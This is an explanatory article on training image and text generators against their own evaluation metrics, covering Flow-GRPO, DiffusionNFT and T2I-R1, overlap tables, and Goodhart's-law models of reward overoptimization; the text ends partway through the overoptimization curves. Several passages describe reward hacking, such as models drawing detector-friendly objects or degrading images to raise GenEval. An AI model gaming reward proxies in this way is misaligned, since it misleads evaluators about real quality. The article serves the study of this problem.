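# Training on the evaluation metrics and judging how much of the reported gain is real

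## How an evaluation metric becomes a training reward

In machine learning, a metric is an automated procedure that scores a model's output. Developers of generative models, which produce text, images or speech, depend on metrics because human ratings are slow and expensive. An evaluation suite consists of all the metrics, judge models and test prompts used to produce a report of a model's quality.

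Training adjusts a model to raise a number called the reward. Many papers instead describe lowering a loss, which is the reward with its sign reversed. To see what a round of training achieved, developers compare the trained model with the base model, which is the model before that training.

Many developers use the same procedure to train a model and to evaluate it. Training and evaluation overlap when some component of the evaluation suite also shaped the model's training or the selection of its outputs. A metric that did so is a trained-on metric, and one that played no part in either is a held-out metric. In machine translation, tuning and evaluating a system with the same or related metrics is called metric interference, a term from the subtitle of *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025). When a trained-on metric rises, the score alone does not distinguish better outputs from habits that the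 metric happens to reward.

### GenEval and Flow-GRPO

Image generation offers an unusually clear case because both the metric, GenEval, and the trained model are public. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) introduced the metric in *GENEVAL* to check whether an image matches each part of its prompt. Its 553 short prompts fill templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]" and cover six tasks: one object, two objects, a count of two to four, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given relative position, and two objects with a colour each.

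An object detector trained on the photo collection COCO draws a box around each object in the image. The program counts the boxes to get the number of objects and compares the boxes' centres to get their relative positions. To check colour, it crops the image to the box and paints the background grey, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, picks the colour phrase that fits best. An image passes only if every requested element is right. The score is the share of images that pass in each task, averaged across the six tasks.

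Ghosh and colleagues compared these verdicts with human answers on 1,200 images. GenEval matched the annotators 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between annotators. Its known weak spots were objects with holes (which cause errors in the colour check), overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art.

Two years later Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, turned this check into a reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a publicly available image generator. Their method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and shifts towards what scored well. For each training prompt the model draws a group of 24 images, and GenEval's official pipeline examines every one. Image $i$ with reward $r_i$ then receives an advantage

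$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation come from the group. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative one less likely. A further term, the KL penalty, charges the model for drifting away from the base model.

The reward gives partial credit to images that the metric would fail. On counting prompts it equals $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects found and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number requested. A picture with three giraffes instead of four gets a reward of 0.75, though GenEval would mark it wrong. Colour and position prompts give part of the reward for the right objects and the rest for the right colour or arrangement. Liu and colleagues generated the training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and included more prompts for tasks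 the base model did badly on, with seven position prompts for every colour prompt and no single-object prompts.

The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, with position rising from 0.24 to 0.99 and counting from 0.50 to 0.95. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, closely reproduced the overall scores, getting 0.64 and 0.94 on fresh images from the two public models. Other papers have since adopted this set-up. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026), for example, uses Flow-GRPO's three training tasks, with rewards from GenEval, a text-reading program and PickScore (a model of human preferences between images), and reports its task results on the same three measures.

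### Reward, filter and selector

Flow-GRPO uses the metric directly as the reward. If a metric changes smoothly with the output, a developer can treat it as a loss and calculate which small change to each of the model's weights would improve the score. This does not work for GenEval, because a count of boxes jumps from three to four with nothing in between. Reinforcement learning still works because it needs only the scores of finished samples. The same is true of BLEU, a translation metric from 2002 that counts the short word sequences an output shares with a human reference. Developers still want to use BLEU as a reward, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) presents a version that runs on graphics processors so that computing the score no longer holds up training.

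A metric can also be used to filter the training data. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of this as comparison methods for Flow-GRPO, which beat both. In the first, the model generated a group of images for each prompt, and they fine-tuned it on the image with the highest reward. In the second, they also kept the image with the lowest reward and trained the model to prefer the best to the worst. The loss in the first version trains the model only to reproduce the selected images and does not include the metric. Someone who audits the model by reading only the loss function will therefore miss the overlap between the evaluation metric and the one used to select the training images.

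The third route leaves the model's weights unchanged. In best-of-N, as Bhatnagar (2026) describes it in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, one draws N images for the same prompt and keeps the one that a picker selects. With 2,048 images per prompt, this raised the image generator SANA 1.5 from 0.81 to 0.96 on GenEval. The picker was a vision-language model (a model that takes in both images and text), separate from GenEval but trained on similar prompts. According to *SANA 1.5* (2025), its training data comprised two million examples with prompts in the GenEval style. Zhang and Liu tested best-of-N with the reward itself as the picker. Without any training, choosing among eight images from the base model recovered 73% of Flow-GRPO's gain on a strict version of the score that demands exactly the requested number of objects, though each delivered image required generating eight.

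### The case for optimizing the metric

The idea of training on the test metric started as a repair. Around 2015, text generators learned to predict the next word of a human-written text, given the correct words before it. Developers then judged them on whole sentences that the models had written unaided, using BLEU or ROUGE, a related metric that measures how much of a human reference the output recovers. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, saw two faults in this arrangement. The model never met its own mistakes during training, so at test time one wrong word could lead to another, a problem they named exposure bias. The training objective also rated single words, while the test rated the entire sequence. Their remedy was to minimize

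$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}[\,r(w)\,]$$

where $w$ is a complete text drawn from the model $p_\theta$ and $r(w)$ is its BLEU or ROUGE score. Starting from a random model failed, because a program that picks blindly among some 10,000 words hardly ever writes anything worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with a conventionally trained model and handed each sentence over to the new objective from the end backwards, typically two or three words at a time.

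Scores rose by one to three points on summarization, translation and image captioning. For summarization, where the task was to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article, Ranzato and colleagues also scored the models on the metric they had not trained on:

| Trained on | ROUGE-2 score | BLEU score |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| ROUGE-2 | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| BLEU | 15.1 | 9.32 |

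They took these figures as evidence that one should train on the metric used at test time. The figures also suggest that gains on one metric may not carry over to another. Training on BLEU raised ROUGE by about two points, so part of what that model learned did carry over, but training on ROUGE pushed BLEU below its starting point. Judged by ROUGE alone, both look like clear improvements. Since both metrics are automated, neither shows which headlines a reader would prefer.

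The original argument for training on metrics still holds. If developers care about whole outputs, an objective that scores whole outputs is closer to what they want than next-word prediction, and the metrics have improved since BLEU. A metric that agrees with people almost as often as people agree with each other is a reasonable reward. Using it also avoids a large amount of human rating. Flow-GRPO had 33,199 distinct training prompts, by Zhang and Liu's count, so human raters would have to judge almost 800,000 images in a single pass with 24 images per prompt.

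There is also evidence that such training can teach something general. Liu and colleagues trained a version on 60 kinds of object, and its score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Training on prompts for two to four objects raised accuracy on prompts for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for left-right and up-down arrangement nearly doubled, from 0.285 to 0.545, while the score for texture fell slightly. A quirk of one scoring program would be hard pressed to explain all of these results. But the first two rely on GenEval's style of checking and the last on other automated judges, so they are stronger evidence that the skill carries over to new prompts than of what a person would see.

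### One tool, two research communities

Reward models were a parallel development for language models. They learn to score a model's answers, often from human preferences, and supply the reward during training. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same tool. Both judge the quality of generated content, but developers use reward models to change a model and evaluation metrics to report on it.

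Yet researchers who work on metrics and those who work on reward models rarely cite each other. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total. The count is rough because it relies on keywords such as "metric" and "reward" in titles and abstracts, though the trend was stable across years. To show what reward researchers were missing, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on a benchmark for reward models where the task is to pick the better of two translations. On the hard pairs from English into Chinese, it was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English (59% against 71% from German, and 59% against 77% from Chinese). These results show that reward researchers overlooked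 a useful baseline, but they don't show that metrics are generally the better judges.

Moving metrics between the two fields can complicate model evaluation. The translation metric BLEURT appeared in 2020 and went through the annual comparison of translation metrics. By 2021, researchers were trying it as a reward. When a metric is used this way, it is no longer held out for the models trained on it. Gehrmann therefore wants the two fields to share methods without merging, and cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

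### Leaked tests and reward hacking

Training on a metric is a different problem from leaked test answers. In a leak, the training data contains the test items, so a language model trained on an exam and its solutions can recite the solutions without being able to work them out. Removing the test items from the training data fixes this. Liu and colleagues did so, and also removed variants that only swap the order of two objects. Zhang and Liu confirm that none of the 553 test prompts is among the training prompts. The test prompts were therefore new to the model, but training had used the same detector, colour classifier and sentence templates as the test.

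Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that do not serve the real goal or that harm it. When Liu and colleagues removed the KL penalty from Flow-GRPO, for example, the model still reached 0.95 on GenEval, but its images became visibly worse. Their score on DeQA, a model that rates blur, distortion and similar defects, was 2.77, compared with 4.07 for the base model and 4.01 with the penalty. The GenEval score did not reflect this decline because GenEval checks objects, not picture quality.

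A held-out metric exposed the damage here, but held-out metrics do not always do so. In a run with PickScore as the reward and no KL penalty, the quality metrics stayed high while different random starting points produced nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues suspected that PickScore and the quality metrics overlap. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2026), which follows the same set-up, reports seven "unseen" metrics as a guard against reward hacking. One of the seven is PickScore, which is also the reward in one of the paper's three training tasks. When the model from that task is evaluated with PickScore, only the prompts are unseen.

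A score can also rise more than quality does without any damage to the images. When the prompt is "a purple bear", the base model draws a purple toy bear. The detector classifies it as a "teddy bear", which is a separate category, so GenEval marks the image wrong. The version of Flow-GRPO without the KL penalty learned to draw the kind of bear that the detector recognizes as a bear. Its score on this prompt went up, though a person might well have accepted the toy.

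Errors of this kind have become common as image generators have improved. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected more than 23,000 human annotations and found that GenEval now rejects many images that people accept. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a larger version of the model in Flow-GRPO, scores 69.6% by GenEval and 77.0% by human judgement. The gap for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is 17.7 points. In an audit reported in *EPIC* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong. Some of the difference between 0.63 and a perfect score was therefore probably due to GenEval's errors, and a model in training can gain those points by drawing objects in the way the detector recognises.

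Measuring how much of a reported gain is real requires an independent check, one that shares no model, training data or typical errors with the reward. Human judgement is the usual choice, provided the raters don't know which model made each image. Bhatnagar has since collected human labels for the Flow-GRPO model on 398 new prompts. The surviving share of a gain is the gain on the independent check divided by the gain on the metric used for training, with both on the same scale. For Flow-GRPO, the gain on the training metric, GenEval, was 0.32.

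## Listing what the training and the evaluation share

A paper on a trained model may report eight scores, only a few of them from held-out metrics. The first step in any assessment is to find out which, most easily with a table. The rows list everything that shaped the model or the choice of its outputs: rewards, data filters, pickers, training prompts, and any decision the developers made by comparing results, such as when to stop training. The columns list the components of the evaluation suite. Each cell records what its row and column have in common.

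The columns should name scoring models as well as benchmarks, because one benchmark can use several. T2I-CompBench, for example, tests whether image generators combine objects, colours and positions as prompted. According to *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), which describes an enlarged version, it scores colours, shapes and textures with BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about images, and positions with UniDet, an object detector. A reward that also came from an object detector overlaps more with the position score than with the colour score.

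### Degrees of overlap

Training and evaluation overlap most when they use the same metric. Flow-GRPO uses GenEval for both. Its reward gives partial credit, but this is still the same metric because the same detector finds the objects.

The overlap is weaker when the trained-on metric is only one component of a composite score. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (2024), T2I-CompBench's "3-in-1" score combines BLIP-VQA, UniDet and CLIP's measure of how well image and prompt match. In speech enhancement, the quality metric PESQ is part of several composite scores. It helps to look at a composite's components separately. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues trained a small image generator on HPS, a model of human preferences between images. They then tested it on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world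 knowledge. WISE does not include HPS, and its total score is 0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetic appeal. The total rose from 0.278 to 0.359. The aesthetic grade, which measures something HPS rewards, supplied 29% of the rise despite having only a tenth of the weight.

When a language model is the judge, developers can keep the same judge for the test but change its instructions, or keep the same rubric (the written list of criteria) but change the judge. Either way, a fault that was missed in training may be missed again in the test.

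A metric that differs from the training reward may still have been trained on similar data or built on the same model. Hong and colleagues list HPSv2 and PickScore as versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, the aesthetic score as a small network on top of CLIP, and ImageReward, another preference model, as built on BLIP. In their HPS run, the aesthetic score rose along with the reward, while measures of how well images matched their prompts fell. PickScore showed no steady rise, even though it is more closely related to HPS than the aesthetic score is. Shared data or a shared base model is a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't prove that the score is inflated.

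A metric with separate ancestry can still be unreliable. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one with visible artifacts. ImageReward did best of the eight existing metrics they tried, but it scored the sound image higher in only 133 pairs. HPS did so in 108, little better than chance. Bhatnagar found that related judges can also mislead, by either overstating or understating a gain. People put one image from Flow-GRPO 5.5 points ahead of the best of 16 from the base model. A judge that applied GenEval's rules with another detector gave almost twice that gap. A vision-language judge of the same kind as the one that picked the best of 16 showed no gap.

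Shared prompt templates are a milder overlap. Bhatnagar's 398 test prompts contain combinations that were absent from Flow-GRPO's training, but they keep GenEval's wording. A model trained on thousands of prompts of the form "a photo of a ..." could do less well when users write requests in their own words.

The overlap is weakest when developers use the test metric only to choose among checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their test scores differ only by independent chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will then score about 1.5 points above their average. That is small beside a gain of 32 points, but it can account for all of a reported improvement of one or two points. The effect grows with the number of options, so ranking this overlap as the weakest is only a rule of thumb. Best-of-N sampling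 applies the same kind of selection to every image when it uses the metric to choose the output.

### Flow-GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three rewards, so each model needs its own table. For the one trained on GenEval it looks like this:

| What shaped the model | GenEval | T2I-CompBench++ | Aesthetic score, PickScore | DeQA, ImageReward, UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
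| GenEval reward | Same metric | Similar rules for position, different detector | CLIP, which also checks colours in GenEval | No shared scorer found |
| Training prompts | Same templates, different prompts | Different objects and relations | Different prompts | Different prompts |
| Mix of tasks in training | Chosen from the base model's accuracy on GenEval's six tasks | None found | None found | None found |

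The last column has the least overlap, partly because its metrics measure something else. DeQA scores can reveal damaged images, but not whether a picture contains four giraffes. ImageReward scores do partly reflect how well an image matches its prompt, and they rose a little, from 0.87 to 1.03, on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts. T2I-CompBench++ is more informative about the trained skill because it tests positions with a different detector.

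The model trained to write legible text has a stronger overlap on its main score, which rose from 0.59 to 0.92. Its reward is

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\ 0\right)$$

where $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the text in the image and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. Liu and colleagues state that this reward is also their metric of text accuracy. GPT-4o wrote both the 20,000 training prompts and the 1,000 test prompts, and all of them ask for a sign that says something. For the third model the reward was PickScore, which appears again in both its task score and its DrawBench results.

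### DiffusionNFT

In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on five rewards together: GenEval, text accuracy, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches its prompt. They reported results on all five and on three more metrics that they call "out-of-domain".

| What shaped the model | GenEval, text accuracy | PickScore, HPSv2.1, CLIPScore | Aesthetic score (out-of-domain) | ImageReward, UnifiedReward (out-of-domain) |
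|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval and text rewards | Same metrics | CLIP, through GenEval's colour check | CLIP, through GenEval's colour check | No shared scorer found |
| PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore rewards | CLIP, through GenEval's colour check | Same metrics | Same parent model, CLIP | Similar goal: predicting human preference |
| Training prompts | Flow-GRPO's training sets, so the same templates | Different collection | Different collection | Different collection |

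Five of the eight scores are therefore trained-on metrics. Zheng and colleagues are open about this and shade the trained-on scores grey in their results. Whether the other three count as independent is harder to settle, but their runs with a single reward give a clue:

| Model | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with guidance | 5.36 | 0.85 | 3.03 |
| Trained on GenEval alone | 5.33 | 0.68 | 2.91 |
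| Trained on text accuracy alone | 5.19 | 0.37 | 2.81 |
| Trained on PickScore alone | 6.17 | 1.29 | 3.40 |
| Trained on all five rewards | 6.01 | 1.49 | 3.49 |

Guidance is a standard sampling technique that makes an image match its prompt more closely. The trained models generate images without it, but Zheng and colleagues switched it on when they scored the text-accuracy model on these three metrics. Only the runs with a preference reward beat the base model with guidance, which is how people normally use it. This could mean that training on PickScore led the model to draw pictures that people like better, and that the three metrics reflect this improvement. It could equally mean that all four metrics give higher scores to the same style. The paper's scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

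The size of the reported gain also depends on the starting point. The abstract gives a rise on GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98, but 0.24 is the base model's score without guidance, and 0.98 is the score of a model trained on GenEval alone. The base model scores 0.63 with guidance, and the model trained on all five rewards reaches 0.94.

### T2I-R1

*T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains Janus-Pro-7B, a model that handles both text and images, to write a plan for the picture and then draw it. The reward is the average of three scores. HPS estimates human preference. GroundingDINO, an object detector, looks for the requested objects and checks their number or position. GIT, a question-answering model, receives a short question about each object, such as "a red dog?", and the score is the probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no".

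| What shaped the model | T2I-CompBench: colour, shape, texture | T2I-CompBench: position | WISE | GenAI-Bench, TIIF-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | None found | None found | Similar goal to the aesthetic grade | Unknown |
| GroundingDINO | Both depend on the object being present | Similar rule, different detector | None found | Unknown |
| GIT | Same kind of question, different model | None found | None found | Unknown |
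| Training prompts | Partly from the benchmark's own training set | Partly from the benchmark's own training set | Different prompts | No shared source reported |
| Choices based on results | Seven reward combinations compared on this benchmark | Seven reward combinations compared on this benchmark | Planning instruction adjusted for this benchmark | None reported |

The two T2I-CompBench columns have some overlap in almost every row, although no cell is marked "same metric". According to *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), BLIP-VQA also splits a prompt into questions that are each about one object and one attribute. *InfSplign* (2025) explains that UniDet's score for positions depends on the centres of the two boxes and how far they overlap. GroundingDINO's reward uses direction, distance and overlap in much the same way. The benchmark's 1,000 position prompts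 come from one collection, with 700 used for training and 300 for testing.

The colour score rose from 0.636 to 0.813 and the position score from 0.206 to 0.338. Neither figure is an independent check, because the training and the evaluation have so much in common. WISE shares less with the training, and its score also rose a good deal, from 0.35 to 0.54. None of the rewards measures world knowledge, but the written plan is a plausible reason for the gain, because it lets the model work out before drawing, for example, that the flower grown in Amsterdam's country is the tulip. The WISE result still calls for some caution, because Jiang and colleagues changed the planning instruction for WISE to get better-aligned results.

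They also compared four choices of reward by having eight graduate students rank the images on visual appeal alone, with 3 points for first place and 0 for last. The model trained only on GIT's answers averaged 0.22 points, against 2.06 for the final model, even though its colour score was slightly higher (0.817 against 0.813). The colour score may have been accurate, since the students did not judge whether the colours were right, but it did not predict which images they preferred.

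### Why new test prompts are not enough

Authors often answer concerns about overlap by saying that no test prompt was in the training set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UniRL-Zero*, followed Flow-GRPO and trained an image generator on 50,000 randomly generated GenEval prompts, none from the test set. The GenEval score rose from 0.69 to 0.80, and to 0.85 when the model first used reasoning to rewrite the prompt.

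Keeping the test prompts separate from the training prompts rules out the possibility that the model scored well by training on the test prompts. A high score on new prompts means that what the model learned applies beyond its training prompts, but this may include the scorer's biases, which apply to new prompts too. If a detector recognises one style of bear more readily than another, it will do so whether or not the prompt was in the training set.

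In an initial test of their method, Wang and colleagues rewarded one model for images that compress to small JPEG files and another for images that compress to large ones. File sizes moved in the rewarded direction both times. Measuring file sizes on new prompts would have shown that the training method works, but not that the pictures were better. A GenEval score means more than a file size because it agrees fairly well with human judgments, but testing on new prompts alone can't show how well it still agrees after training.

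Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, separated their data more thoroughly. A language model answers questions about what one AI agent in a team knew and how its partner should have acted. The 39 training questions and 28 test questions come from different multi-agent systems. Training and testing both use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. An answer earned the reward in training if it scored above 0.2 and passed the test if it scored above 0.4. Ishfaq and Melo write that "circularity is controlled by source separation". The separation prevents a model from passing by reciting training answers, but it would not stop a model from learning to repeat likely words from the question. The stricter cutoff makes that harder but doesn't prevent it. Training barely changed the weights, and every version, including the untrained one, passed the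 same 2 questions, so there was no gain to explain. Ishfaq and Melo list word overlap as a limitation that a conclusive study would have to address.

### Where to find the facts

Papers usually list the rewards in the method section or under "experimental setup". The exact versions tend to be in an appendix. Liu and colleagues, for example, link there to PickScore and the four models they used to check image quality, but they leave out GenEval's detector and the program that reads the text in images, so even a careful appendix can be incomplete. The reader may need a second paper to trace the training prompts. Zheng and colleagues say that they use Flow-GRPO's training and test sets, so the details are in Liu and colleagues' paper. Scoring models may also require other papers. Jiang and colleagues say that they follow the official settings of their four benchmarks, so the reader has to look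 up each benchmark's own paper. That is why two benchmarks share a column marked "unknown" in the table for T2I-R1.

Selection is the hardest row to fill in. Signs of it appear in ablation tables, which compare versions of a method, and in remarks about adjusting a setting for one benchmark. Curves of the test score during training are another sign, because the developers could see the score when deciding when to stop. Bhatnagar's study is a good model for reporting selection. It fixed the picker, the number of samples and the main test using separate development prompts before generating any test image.

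If a fact is missing from the paper, it may be in the released code, which normally includes the reward function and prompt files. Otherwise the cell should read "unknown" rather than "none", because a reader can't tell an unreported overlap from no overlap, and that column can't serve as an independent check. If a paper names no development set, the safest assumption is that the test score influenced the choice of checkpoint. Such gaps are common and are not a sign of bad faith.

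## Why the score rises more than the quality

An overlap between training and evaluation would do no damage if the metric measured quality exactly. No metric does, so write the score of an output as

$$m = q + e$$

where $q$ is the quality of the output, expressed on the metric's scale, and $e$ is the metric's error. When the average score rises from the base model to the trained model, the rise equals the gain in quality plus any change in the average error. A metric that overrates every output by the same amount therefore still reports the gain correctly. The trouble with training on a metric is that an output can earn a high score by being good or by being overrated, and training encourages both.

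### The simplest case

Suppose that $q$ and $e$ are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero across the outputs for one prompt. The average quality of outputs with a given score then lies on a straight line:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid m] = \frac{\text{cov}(q,m)}{\text{var}(m)}\,m = \frac{\text{var}(q)}{\text{var}(q)+\text{var}(e)}\,m$$

The first step is a standard property of normal variables. The second follows from independence, which makes the covariance of $q$ with $q+e$ equal to the variance of $q$. Selecting outputs by their score therefore raises quality by only $\text{var}(q)/\text{var}(m)$ times the rise in the score. In this model, that fraction is the surviving share of the gain, and it equals the squared correlation between the score and quality. The surviving share is 81% for a metric that correlates 0.9 with quality and 25% for one that correlates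 0.5.

The correlation between the metric and quality must be measured among outputs for the same prompt. Across a whole test set, a metric can correlate well with quality merely because hard prompts produce both poor pictures and low scores. That kind of correlation is little help in choosing between 16 pictures for one prompt.

Let both variances equal 1. The score has a variance of 2, a standard deviation of 1.41 and a correlation of 0.71 with quality. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so best-of-16 raises the score by 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality rises by half of that, 1.25, and the other half is error.

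A held-out metric $m' = q + e'$ rises by a fraction $(\text{var}(q) + \text{cov}(e,e'))/\text{var}(m)$ of the rise in the trained-on metric. If its errors are just as large, the results are:

| Measured with | Rise after best-of-16 |
|---|---|
| Trained-on metric | 2.50 |
| Held-out metric whose errors correlate 0.5 with those of the trained-on metric | 1.87 |
| Held-out metric with unrelated errors | 1.25 |
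| Quality itself | 1.25 |

The metric with unrelated errors gives the true gain, even though it is no more accurate on a single output than the trained-on metric. Its errors did not affect which outputs were selected, so they average out over many prompts. A metric with partly shared errors still overstates the gain by half. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* measured distortions of this kind between related translation metrics.

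Selecting from more candidates widens the gap between the score gain and the quality gain, but quality still accounts for half of the score gain. Best-of-1,000 would raise the score by 4.58 points and quality by 2.29. In this model, quality never falls, however many candidates there are.

### Goodhart's law

This shortfall is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar wording, about a measure that becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four mechanisms, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied to language models:

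- *Regressional*: selecting on a noisy measure also selects for noise, as in the calculation above. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is choosing basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: optimization pushes outputs out of the range in which the measure tracked the goal.
- *Causal*: the measure rewards a feature that only accompanies quality. Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it informative.
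- *Adversarial*: the model actively manipulates the measure.

Errors that depend on quality complicate the regressional case. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) keeps the normal distributions but lets $q$ and $e$ have a covariance $c$. If $a$ is the variance of quality and $b$ is the variance of the error, the fraction becomes $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$, which can be negative. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, each extra point of score comes with a quarter of a point less quality. But such a metric correlates negatively with quality from the start, so anyone who compared it with human ratings would notice. As long as the distributions are normal, a metric that correlates positively with human ratings on the base model's outputs cannot make quality first rise and then fall.

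### Rare, large errors

Suppose a metric is exact except for a bug that adds 10 points to one output in a hundred, whatever its quality. If quality has a variance of 1, this metric correlates 0.71 with quality, the same as in the normal example. A batch of 16 usually contains no affected output, and best-of-16 raises quality by about 1.5. A batch of 100 contains at least one affected output 63% of the time, and best-of-100 then picks it. Quality rises by only about 1.1, while the score rises by about 7.3. With normal errors, best-of-100 would have raised quality by about 1.8, so the correlation alone could not have predicted the difference.

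In this example, quality recovers under still harder selection because the affected outputs all get the same 10 points and the best of them wins. It need not recover if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail, the average quality of outputs above a score threshold falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. A very high score is then far more likely to come from one enormous error than from high quality, so it is almost no evidence of quality. A KL penalty does not rule this out, because a model can get a huge average reward while producing the extreme outputs so rarely that it barely departs from the base model.

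El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. When quality has an upper limit and the errors are exponentially distributed, quality rises and then levels off. When the errors follow a power law, which has a heavier tail, quality rises, drops sharply and ends where it began. They call the effect weak Goodhart when further optimization is useless and strong Goodhart when it is harmful.

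Real metrics may not have such heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and one of them also on 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards looked roughly normal, with one ambiguous case. A search for texts with extreme rewards also found too little to exploit. A score with a fixed ceiling, such as GenEval's, cannot have heavy-tailed errors, though it can have bugs like the one above.

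Even without heavy tails, errors can undermine selection if they are larger for some outputs than for others. Kwa and colleagues describe a metric that is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. The metric is unbiased at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to middling outputs with large positive errors, so selection can never raise average quality much. The researchers suspect that some dependence between error and quality, rather than heavy tails, explains why quality falls in experiments.

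### Outputs unlike those used to validate the metric

The explanation so far assumes that the metric's errors stay the same as selection becomes stricter. But training can also produce outputs that the base model would almost never have produced, and nobody has checked the metric on those. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It learns to reward length and continues to do so past the point where more words help.

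A reported correlation with human judgement describes only the outputs it was measured on. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the base model's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base model's. In its traffic example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people normally do. A controller trained on speed can drive differently and do worse than ordinary drivers.

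*Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than selection for noise, because behaviour can change sharply as optimization gets stronger. For example, GenEval's agreement with annotators was measured on images from the generators available in 2023, not on images from a model trained for thousands of steps against GenEval's detector.

### Goals the metric does not measure

Quality usually has several parts, and a metric may cover only some of them. For example, Flow-GRPO lost picture quality when trained without the KL penalty. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when to expect this. In its model, a person cares about several attributes, a limited resource forces trade-offs between them, and the optimizer's objective includes only some. If optimization converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value, because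 lowering that attribute further would free resources to raise the objective.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. No attribute can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 5 points of each. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, optimization raises those two to 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero. The objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the real total falls from 20 to 14.1.

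How much training on a metric harms the attributes the metric neglects depends on how far those attributes can fall and on how much they compete with the score for the model's resources. If a model can draw the right number of giraffes without using anything it needs for sharp, natural pictures, training on the count need not make the pictures worse. The KL penalty in Flow-GRPO seems to have prevented most of the damage while lowering the score only slightly, which suggests that the competition there was mild.

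### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how quality changes as optimization gets stronger. This would have taken a huge number of human ratings, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it compare pairs of answers from a language model, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Finally, they optimized the language model against a proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

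They measured the strength of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model $\pi$ and the initial one $\pi_0$,

$$\text{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible answers to a prompt. It is zero when the two models behave identically. For best-of-N they used the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 1.84 for 16 samples and about 10 for 60,000. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in the gold score followed

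$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

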